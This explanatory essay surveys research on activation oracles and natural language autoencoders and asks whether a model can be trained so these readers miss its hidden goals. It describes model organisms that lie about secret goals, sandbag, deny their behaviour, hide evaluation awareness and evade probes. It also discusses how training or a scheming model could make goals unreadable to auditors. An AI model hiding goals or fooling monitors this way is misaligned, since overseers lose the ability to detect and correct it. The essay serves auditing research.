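# Can a model be trained so that activation oracles cannot read its hidden goals?

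## Hidden goals and what it means to evade an oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about the internal workings of another language model. Auditors want these tools because a model's own answers can be false or incomplete, and the numbers it computes while producing them might contain the missing information. A hidden goal is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. An oracle might be able to name such a goal, but training might also make the goal unreadable to the oracle, by accident or by design. To tell whether this has happened, we first need to define what counts as evading an oracle, which is difficult.

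A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a running vector called the residual stream connects the layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, so that $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the layer adds.

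Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill or style. The experiments below use it to give models a secret. Researchers often fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. An oracle is typically a copy of the audited model with its own adapter.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a classifier that detects one property. It converts a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $h$ into a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An auditor has to train a new probe for each property but can type any question to an oracle.

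To check whether an oracle works, researchers need a model whose secret they already know, so they train one to have a specific flaw or secret. They call this a model organism. Ultimately, they care about scheming, in which a model behaves well under observation so that it can pursue a hidden goal later.

### Why the model's answers settle little

Asking a model about its goals works badly as a way to learn them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that this is partly because standard training rewards models for accurate statements about the world but not about themselves. Models can also learn not to confess. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Before training against confession, models that had learned their behaviour from documents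 describing it confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from example conversations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the rates were about 2% and 1%. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more often than the model they were built from.

After training like that, a lie and an honest denial can consist of the same words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One of them has the goal and the other does not. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts tells the two apart. A probe on the activations did, with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 50% is guessing.)

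That is about the strongest case for reading activations. On five other tests of misconduct, including flattery and cheating on coding tasks, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a mean AUROC of 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for asking the model directly. A separate model that read only the transcript scored higher than both, at 0.828. Since oracles don't beat questioning by a wide margin everywhere, the argument for them is that a model hiding something well may leave no evidence of it in the transcript.

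### Taboo, and four questions about a secret

In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based a model organism on this game. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on conversations in which the assistant hints at a common noun, with a different noun for each copy. The noun never appears in the conversations, so the model must infer it from the hints. The model also learns never to confirm the word, even when the user guesses it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) open *Activation Oracles* with the same game. In their example, a model hints at "tree" without saying it, and an oracle that receives the model's activations names both the game and the word.

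A secret noun is a long way from a secret plan. What Taboo offers is a known right answer and a model that has to use its secret on every turn. It also makes it easy to separate four questions that people often run together:

- Does the model say the word?
- Do its activations carry the word?
- Can some classifier decode the word from the activations?
- Does the oracle put the word into words of its own?

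A model can partly reveal something without stating it outright. When Cywiński and colleagues asked their Taboo models for the secret word, the models never gave it. But a second language model that saw only their hints guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of the models. An oracle that answers "tree" may also have worked it out from a hint about bark and leaves. What a model says also depends on when somebody asks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Asked after the fact, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought the subject up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

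The most important question is whether the activations carry the word, which nobody can observe directly. The usual argument is that a model has to represent a secret internally to act on it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) state this as the premise behind their use of internal tools in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. It is very plausible for Taboo, since it is hard to see how a model could keep inventing apt hints for "tree" without representing trees internally. It is less obvious for a diffuse goal that might consist of many small habits. If a reader recovers the word, that shows the activations carry it, or at least carry enough to guess it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the word is absent, because a different reader might still recover it.

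In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of five secret words a Taboo model was hiding. The probes were right nearly every time, even on prompts unrelated to the game. But the training and test data included activations from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could score well by distinguishing the models rather than detecting the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore treat success on unrelated prompts as evidence of a lasting trace, and do not claim that the model is using the word there.

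Finally, an oracle can fail to report something that a probe decodes. Bersia and Gaintseva call the step from a represented concept to a correct verbal answer "AO-verbalizability", because a model can represent a concept without the oracle giving the right answer. An oracle can also report something the model doesn't represent. In a post on the method, Anthropic describes a model that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle might draw that conclusion from the clues and report it as the model's own.

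### Three conditions for evasion

With those questions apart, evasion can have a fairly exact meaning. A model evades a reader when all of the following hold:

1. The behaviour survives.
2. The hidden content is still in use when the reader looks.
3. The reader's hit rate falls to what it would be on a model without the secret.

A model has evaded an oracle only if it still shows the behaviour that the oracle fails to report. Suppose further training leaves the Taboo model hinting at rivers in one turn and hammers in the next, and the oracle stops answering "tree". This is not evasion, because the model no longer has the secret and the oracle's change is correct. The same distinction applies to confessions, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour separately from how often models admitted to it.

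Preserved behaviour isn't enough to show that a model still has its secret, because the model could produce that behaviour without representing the secret. For example, a Taboo model could memorise a dozen stock hints about trees and recite them whatever the user asks. It would pass a weak test, though its activations need not represent "tree". A better test makes the model apply the secret in new situations. For their model organisms, Cywiński and colleagues devised tasks that a model can do well only if it knows the secret. They invited the Taboo model to give hints for any word it liked, to see whether it chose its secret word. Another organism assumes that the user is of a particular gender but denies knowing it, so they gave it two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models scored far above the original models and close to an original model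 that had the secret in its prompt.

The words "when the reader looks" in the condition on use also matter, because a model may use a goal in some contexts and not in others. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer. It did so on 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors for enterprise customers, and on none of 159 for users on the free tier. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, a probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise users and 2% of the denials to free users. The low rate for free users is not a failure of the probe, since the model was not using the goal with them.

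Another of their organisms is a less clear case. It gets mathematics wrong in English but right in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 63%, but rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the bad behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is only answering questions about itself. They also suspect that the probe has trouble with the way this model reasons about itself, in phrases like "I am trained to" instead of "I do". The model may therefore have had no active belief to hide, or the probe may have been too weak to detect one.

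The hit rate $r(M)$ is the share of trials in which the reader names the secret on model $M$. The baseline is $r(M_0)$, where $M_0$ is a clean base model, an earlier version without the secret. Full evasion means that $r(M)$ was once clearly above $r(M_0)$ and no longer is. The baseline is seldom zero, because random guessing gets the user's gender right half the time, and an oracle can produce a plausible word for a model that has no secret word. If the hit rate drops from 90% to 40% against a baseline of 5%, the hider has partly succeeded, but an auditor with several attempts may still find the goal.

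Without an earlier score, we cannot tell whether an oracle's score has fallen. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, and to keep all talk of testing out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gave them a label for every answer. They then tried ten linear probes, an activation oracle and a third kind of reader on activations from before the sign appears, and none of them beat chance consistently. The training acted only on text and did not reward unreadable activations. This result should not be counted as evasion, because a score near chance cannot show whether the readers were never good enough for this content or the training on text shifted the activations as a side effect.

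Evasion in this sense is relative to a particular method of reading a model's activations. A probe may detect a goal that an oracle misses, or the other way around. Experiments can only test specific methods, so they cannot show that no method could read a goal.

### Where unreadability might come from

Someone with access to a model's weights and an activation oracle could deliberately train the model until the oracle no longer finds the model's hidden goal, perhaps to get it through an audit.

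Training might also produce evasion unintentionally. A developer who wants a model without a hidden goal might consult an oracle during training and keep whichever version gets a clean report. This rule favours both versions that have lost the goal and versions that still have it in a form the oracle cannot read, and it cannot distinguish between them. Selecting versions this way is training pressure in the broad sense, which covers any part of training or model selection that favours models on which a reader reports nothing.

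A scheming model might also evade an oracle on its own, by keeping its goal out of the activations that auditors read. It would have to know or suspect that the oracle exists and have some control over its own activations, while still acting on the goal. The model organisms described above are poor evidence of whether a model could do this on its own, because researchers gave them both their secrets and the tendency to withhold them.

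Restricting access to the model's weights and the oracle helps against an outsider, and keeping the oracle out of training decisions helps prevent accidental evasion. Neither does much against a model that tries to hide its goals itself.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2026) found that a model's harmful behaviour can persist while probes on its activations miss it. Oracles could be harder or easier to evade than probes. A linear probe checks one property in one fixed way, while an oracle can take in many activations at once and answer questions it was not trained on, which may leave less room to hide. But an oracle also has to turn those activations into an answer, and that step can fail even where a probe still finds the content. The probe results don't show whether a model could keep and use its goal while lowering an oracle's hit rate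 to what it would be on a clean base model, or how much of its ability the model would lose in the process.

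## How an oracle turns activations into words

An activation oracle is a chat model with a small adapter and one extra line of arithmetic. The arithmetic and the adapter's training data determine how much of an activation's information can reach the oracle's answer, and where information about a hidden goal might be lost.

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and fine-tuned a language model to do it. An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserted activations into models that had not been trained to interpret them. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the problem with this is that such inputs are unlike anything in the model's training. Pan and colleagues addressed this by training on activations paired with questions and correct answers. They compare their method to training language models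 to answer questions about images. Karvonen and colleagues kept the approach and made the training data much larger and more varied.

### From a vector to an answer

Their procedure has four steps. Here it is with the Taboo model:

1. The auditor runs the audited model on a prompt and saves its activations at one layer, for one token or for many. In the Taboo test the prompt demands the secret word.
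2. The auditor writes a separate prompt for the oracle. It opens with the number of the layer, continues with one placeholder token per saved activation, and ends with a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The placeholder is an ordinary question mark.
3. The oracle starts to process its prompt. After its second layer it has an activation of its own at each placeholder, and the software adds one saved activation to each of these.
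4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer token by token.

The oracle never receives the text that the audited model was processing, so anything correct in its answer has to come from the saved activations, its own general knowledge, or a guess based on the wording of the question.

Let $h$ be the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ the saved activation. The addition in step 3 is

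$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see what happens. Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 10)$. The length of $h$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing $v$ by its own length of 10 gives $(0, 1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$. The oracle continues with $h' = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9)$.

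The length of $v$ does not affect the result. With $v = (0, 1)$ or $v = (0, 5000)$, the oracle would still continue with $(3, 9)$. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the audited model as giving only the direction of its vector. Since the formula rescales each vector separately, an oracle given fifty activations gets no information about which of them were long. Rescaling preserves the proportions within a vector, so an activation that is mostly about the rules of the game and slightly about trees stays that way.

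Auditors can also give an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation on the same text. Subtraction removes what the two have in common, and the formula then scales whatever remains to full length. The oracle therefore receives a slight change from fine-tuning at the same strength as a drastic one, but it also receives a difference that is mostly noise at that strength.

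Karvonen and colleagues chose this formula partly because replacing the reader's activation outright, as Pan and colleagues had done at the first layer, made activations at the placeholders grow during training. They grew about 20-fold when the replacement came after the first layer and about 100,000-fold when it came after the second. Adding a vector of matched length fixed the problem. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, injecting after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores by 1–11% across three tests. On two smaller models, the choice of layer made no significant difference to the training loss.

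The residual stream changes direction sharply at the very start of the model and only gradually afterwards. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) guess in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the second layer works better because a vector from the middle of the audited model fits in better once that early change is over. They also doubled the length of the added vector, which helped slightly overall and raised a score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

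An auditor can take the oracle's words at face value or, for a question with two possible answers, compare the scores that the oracle assigns to each answer before it picks one. Donnelly and colleagues compared scores when they tested whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They put the two options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. The choice between words and scores can matter a lot. In a flattery test by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, mainly because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. The gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

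### What the oracle learns from

Karvonen and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on a copy of the clean base model. With the adapter off, the model serves as the model under study and produces the activations for training, and with the adapter on, it acts as the oracle. The activations come in equal shares from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. For Qwen3-8B, training takes only about 10 hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor.

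The training set has a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before, or after, this point? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The assistant's instructions |

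Context prediction uses equal parts web pages and chat logs. The oracle gets one activation, or several neighbouring ones, and has to produce the tokens either before or after. A model that had the text could easily recover the earlier tokens. In comments on their post about the method, Karvonen and colleagues explain that the exercise is useful because the oracle has only the activations. One of them also calls this something of a trick and is unsure how much more it can achieve.

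Two thirds of the classification examples supply a single activation. An oracle given activations from the whole passage could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead, a shortcut called text inversion. Using one activation makes this harder, though not impossible.

The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues. A system prompt gives the model instructions before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. In some examples, the oracle receives activations only from the user's message, so it has to infer the instructions from their effect on how the model processes that message.

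This is the closest the training comes to a hidden goal. Only about 6% of the examples concern how a model is disposed to behave, and in all of those the disposition comes from instructions in the same conversation. None of the activations come from a fine-tuned model, so no example involves a goal that fine-tuning has put into the weights. An oracle that names a Taboo word is therefore doing something its training never covered. The training also doesn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

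*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes text inversion to training on context prediction, because an oracle that has mostly learned to predict nearby tokens can answer questions by paraphrasing them. But when Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples on Qwen3-8B, the oracle trained with 60% context prediction examples did better on most tests than the one trained with none. Predicting nearby text apparently teaches something that carries over to other questions, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain is just better text inversion.

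Bauer and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the system-prompt questions. They argue that many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations at all, so training on them rewards guessing and vagueness. They replaced these questions with ones written by a language model, which cuts a piece of the audited model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This swap alone raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With several other changes, including text written by the audited model itself, the score reached 0.435. Bauer and colleagues describe the resulting oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use.

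Activation oracles differ in design, so a result from one may not hold for another. For example, the version that Karvonen and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces activations instead of adding to them, reads a single middle layer, and was trained by updating all of the model's weights.

### The natural language autoencoder

Training an oracle requires correct answers, which researchers can supply only for things they already know about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't need these answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The description counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

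An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a full copy of the audited model with a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces one token's input vector in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and the reconstruction is computed from its activation at the last token.

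*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this vector needs a correction, because it is the model's state after processing a description of the activation, not the original text. A learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, converts the first state into the second.

Write $h$ for the original activation and $\hat h$ for the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared distance between them:

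$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

Both vectors have length 1 when they are compared, so the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This distance is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the NLA therefore discards length too.

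Let $\mathcal{L}_0$ be the error of a reader that ignores its input and gives the average activation every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how far an NLA improves on this baseline, and call the score the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

If $\mathcal{L}_0$ is 0.6 and the NLA's error is 0.18, the FVE is $1 - 0.18/0.6 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

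Training has to begin with a warm start, because an untouched copy of the audited model has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of an input token and produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. However, the verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses about what an activation contains, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

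The main phase trains both models together. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, since its output is a vector and its error has a gradient. The verbalizer outputs text, and because words can't change by small amounts, the gradient can't pass back through them. The verbalizer is therefore trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and descriptions with smaller errors get higher rewards. Training then raises the probability of the descriptions that did better than the rest of the group. The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the one before, and it ends at 0.6–0.8.

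This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a code that the reconstructor decodes perfectly but no human understands. Something like this happened in early runs without a warm start, when some verbalizers' text became garbled while their FVE rose. With a warm start, the verbalizer already writes coherent summaries when reinforcement learning begins. A KL penalty in the objective then discourages it from moving far from that way of writing.

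These measures seem to have worked so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only a little, which would be unlikely if the exact wording carried a code. On a separate publicly released NLA, Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions, and this moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the description of an unrelated activation. But the writing gets worse over training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably produce a private code.

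A verbalizer could also cheat by copying out the original text, from which the reconstructor could recompute the activation. Descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it because the training contexts are longer than the 500 tokens available.

### What each design could miss

An oracle can name a goal only if someone knows to ask about it, which Karvonen and colleagues list as a limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and this led the researchers to faulty training data. They find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have revealed this.

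A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can give a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. In a similar case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a story about memorable brand names. Rewording questions also changed their oracles' scores by around 10%. NLA descriptions contain many false details too, but no question has suggested them.

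The difference isn't absolute, since an auditor can also ask an oracle an open question, such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" But an auditor can ask an oracle about a specific suspicion, which isn't possible with an NLA. An NLA describes whatever helps the reconstruction, so the auditor has to notice the important line among hundreds of tokens about other things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning trained verbalizers on Pan and colleagues' questions to turn them into oracles. These did better than oracles trained on the questions alone, but starting from context prediction often worked just as well and took less compute.

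Oracles and NLAs can miss a hidden goal for different reasons because their training rewards differ. An oracle learns to match reference answers on topics that researchers chose, so its ability to read a goal unlike any of those topics depends entirely on generalisation. An NLA learns to reduce reconstruction error, and an FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. If a hidden goal accounts for only a small part of an activation, the verbalizer loses little reward by leaving it out, even if the goal matters a great deal to an auditor.

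Denamganaï found a related weakness. The NLA's reward depends on how well a description fits an activation, not on whether it rules out false accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï tested the effect of this by using the reconstructor to rank descriptions. It ranked the NLA's own description of an activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent descriptions with a single false claim about the conversation, it ranked the correct description higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test covers only one NLA and claims that can be checked against the transcript. Still, an audit for hidden goals depends on distinguishing descriptions that differ by a single claim, such as "the assistant is helping with code"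 and "the assistant is helping with code and means to sabotage it".

The results of both designs also depend on which layers and tokens the auditor chooses. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle takes activations from one layer at a time, but from any number of tokens. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly linearly as the oracle received activations from more positions, and that five neighbouring layers worked better than one. *Reading Between the Layers* likewise found that oracles given several layers did better on classification tasks they had not been trained on.

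An NLA reads one token at one layer, so it can easily miss a goal that lies elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model organism with a hidden drive to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. NLAs for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned this drive, but those for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often named particular habits that resulted from it. Token position can matter just as much. In a blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA descriptions of the tokens next to that remark didn't mention the suspicion.

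Reading every activation to remedy this would take a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens of description per activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also rules out large-scale monitoring during training for now. Training a natural language autoencoder takes more compute as well. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours, compared with 12 processor-hours for Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

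The last difference is which model the reader comes from. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle comes from the base model, so it hasn't learned the fine-tuned model's Taboo word. If it outputs "tree", the word came from the activations or from a guess. In the reward-model study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the model organism itself, as they would when auditing a production model. The organism had learned about the reward model's errors from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, and its NLA sometimes named that study. The verbalizer could have drawn the name from its own weights, which contain the same knowledge. The researchers interpret this as NLA training bringing out what the organism has learned. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to find out whether a model has a hidden goal at all, but it is weaker evidence that the goal was present in the activation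 being examined.

A verbalizer built from a scheming model might inherit its tendency to conceal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may report honestly even where the original model would not, because its reward depends on encoding the whole activation. This is plausible for information that makes up a large part of the activation, but becomes less so the less a goal contributes to reconstructing it.

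### Why a base-trained reader works on fine-tuned models

It isn't obvious that an oracle trained only on a base model's activations should work on a fine-tuned model. The numbers in an activation aren't labeled with what they represent, and there is no reason to expect two models trained separately from scratch to use the same direction for the same concept.

A base model and its fine-tuned descendants are in a different position. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that the oracle and the audited model share all their weights except for their two adapters. For a given prompt $x$, we can write the fine-tuned model's activation as

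$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is whatever fine-tuning has changed. The oracle has plenty of practice with the first term. Whether it can read the second depends on what fine-tuning did. Consider a Taboo model facing a demand for its secret word. The base model has no reason to represent trees here, but the fine-tuned model does. The base model already had a direction for trees, and the easiest way for a short round of fine-tuning to produce good hints is probably to activate that direction in new places. If so, $\delta(x)$ contains something the oracle has already learned to put into words, and only the occasion is new.

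The experiments with activation differences fit this account well, since they give the oracle $\delta(x)$ on its own. Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracles on differences. Even so, an oracle's descriptions of the difference helped an auditing agent work out that one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Bersia and Gaintseva's further tests also fit it. They trained probes for the secret word on Taboo models fine-tuned with one procedure and applied them to models fine-tuned with another. The probes still detected the word in many of these conditions, so different rounds of fine-tuning seem to leave its trace in similar directions. NLAs also seem to transfer between versions of a model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study this carefully.

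The transfer is far from complete. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The fine-tuned models may be partly responsible for the shortfall. They answered open questions about these facts well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly present in the activations.

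Model organisms may also be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations towards that subject, and that simple tools can detect the bias. A model fine-tuned only on Taboo games might represent its secret word in almost all its activations. To reduce this effect, the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were also fine-tuned on ordinary chat, which made up 90% of the data for the Taboo models and 50% for the models trained on harmful advice. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues caution that real post-training changes a model in richer ways than this single-purpose fine-tuning.

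If fine-tuning instead makes the model represent a goal in a direction that the base model hardly used, an oracle trained on the base model would have had no examples linking that direction to words. The shared weights would then give no reason to expect the oracle to name the goal. Training oracles on activations from fine-tuned models might solve this problem, and Bauer and colleagues list it among the ideas they would most like to see explored.

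## What remains readable when a model is trained only to keep quiet

Evasion can be detected only as a drop from an earlier score, and several teams have measured such baseline scores on models trained to withhold something in their answers. The training rewarded discreet answers and sometimes penalised revealing ones, but it scored only the text, not the activations.

### Secrets an oracle could name

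Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model from Cywiński and colleagues, who had already tried many other tools on them. In each test, a prompt directly asked the audited model for its secret, and the model gave a harmless reply. The oracle received the activations for the whole prompt and answered one direct question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept whichever did better on a separate set of prompts.

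On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. That method used the logit lens, which converts a mid-layer activation directly into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Because the oracle was still wrong about four times in five, an auditor who didn't know the word would struggle to pick it out from the wrong guesses.

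Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of tokens. On Taboo, a single activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn works better than activations from the whole prompt. This change alone raised the score of an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' system-prompt questions from 4.4% to 21.6%. The other secrets were easier to read from the whole prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't test which tokens work best, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the whole prompt by default.

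The second secret is an instruction hidden in the prompt in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a meaningless-looking string of characters. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to decode such instructions and follow them without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, again one based on the logit lens. The model has to decode the instruction in every conversation, whereas a Taboo model's word comes only from its weights. This may be why the instruction is easier to recover than the word, although the two tests also use different models.

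The third secret is the user's gender. The oracle identified it correctly 97.0% of the time, or 99.5% when it received only the last ten tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the seven classification datasets used to train the oracle covers a similar task, deciding whether a text is about a man or a woman. That training can't fully explain the result, because an oracle trained without the classification datasets reached 91% at its best setting.

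The oracle did at least as well as the best text-only method on two of the three secrets. That method makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". It did better than the oracle on the third secret, so reading activations isn't always the best way to uncover a secret, even when a model keeps quiet about it.

In their fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that nobody had trained to keep quiet. They fine-tuned two small models separately on bad advice about money, extreme sports and medicine, making six models. An auditing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 received ten oracle descriptions of how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations on an unrelated prompt. In some runs, it could also question the model. The agent then guessed the topic of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

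The average score was about 2, which matched an earlier method for comparing models and slightly beat agents without access to model internals. The earlier method needs around 100 tuning trials for each task. A score of 2 typically means that the agent named the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice anything wrong with the advice. To score a 3, the agent had to hint that something was off or say that the model was misaligned.

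Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the maximum, because only one of the six models had become noticeably misaligned outside its own subject. This is only partly convincing, because the models still gave bad advice within their subjects. An agent that asked the finance model about savings could have noticed that its advice was risky and earned a higher score. It matters for an audit whether a model has only learned about finance, which is harmless, or has learned to give reckless financial advice.

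### One prompt, three different words

To interpret the 21% hit rate, we also need to know how often the oracle would say "tree" about a model that was hiding something else. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for natural language autoencoders in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took four open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta and fine-tuned three copies of each, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", which gave them twelve Taboo models. They then used the verbalizers released for the four original models, without further training, to generate a description for every token of every transcript.

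The verbalizer's descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. Some of these positions come from conversations in which the model was giving hints, so the text itself may have helped. But four of the prompts only ask for the secret and contain none of the three secret words. These prompts are identical for the three Taboo models built on the same original model. On this shared text, the descriptions contained the model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another Taboo model's word at no more than 2.8%.

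The 12% rate is informative because the rate for the comparison models is only 2.8%. If the verbalizer had only learned that talk of secret words tends to involve common nouns, it would output "moon" about as often for the ship model as for the moon model. Text inversion would also produce the same answer for all three models, because the text is the same. Only the fine-tuned weights differ, so the gap has to come from their effect on the activations. In the notation used earlier, 2.8% is an upper estimate of the baseline $r(M_0)$, although the comparison models hide a different word and are not clean base models.

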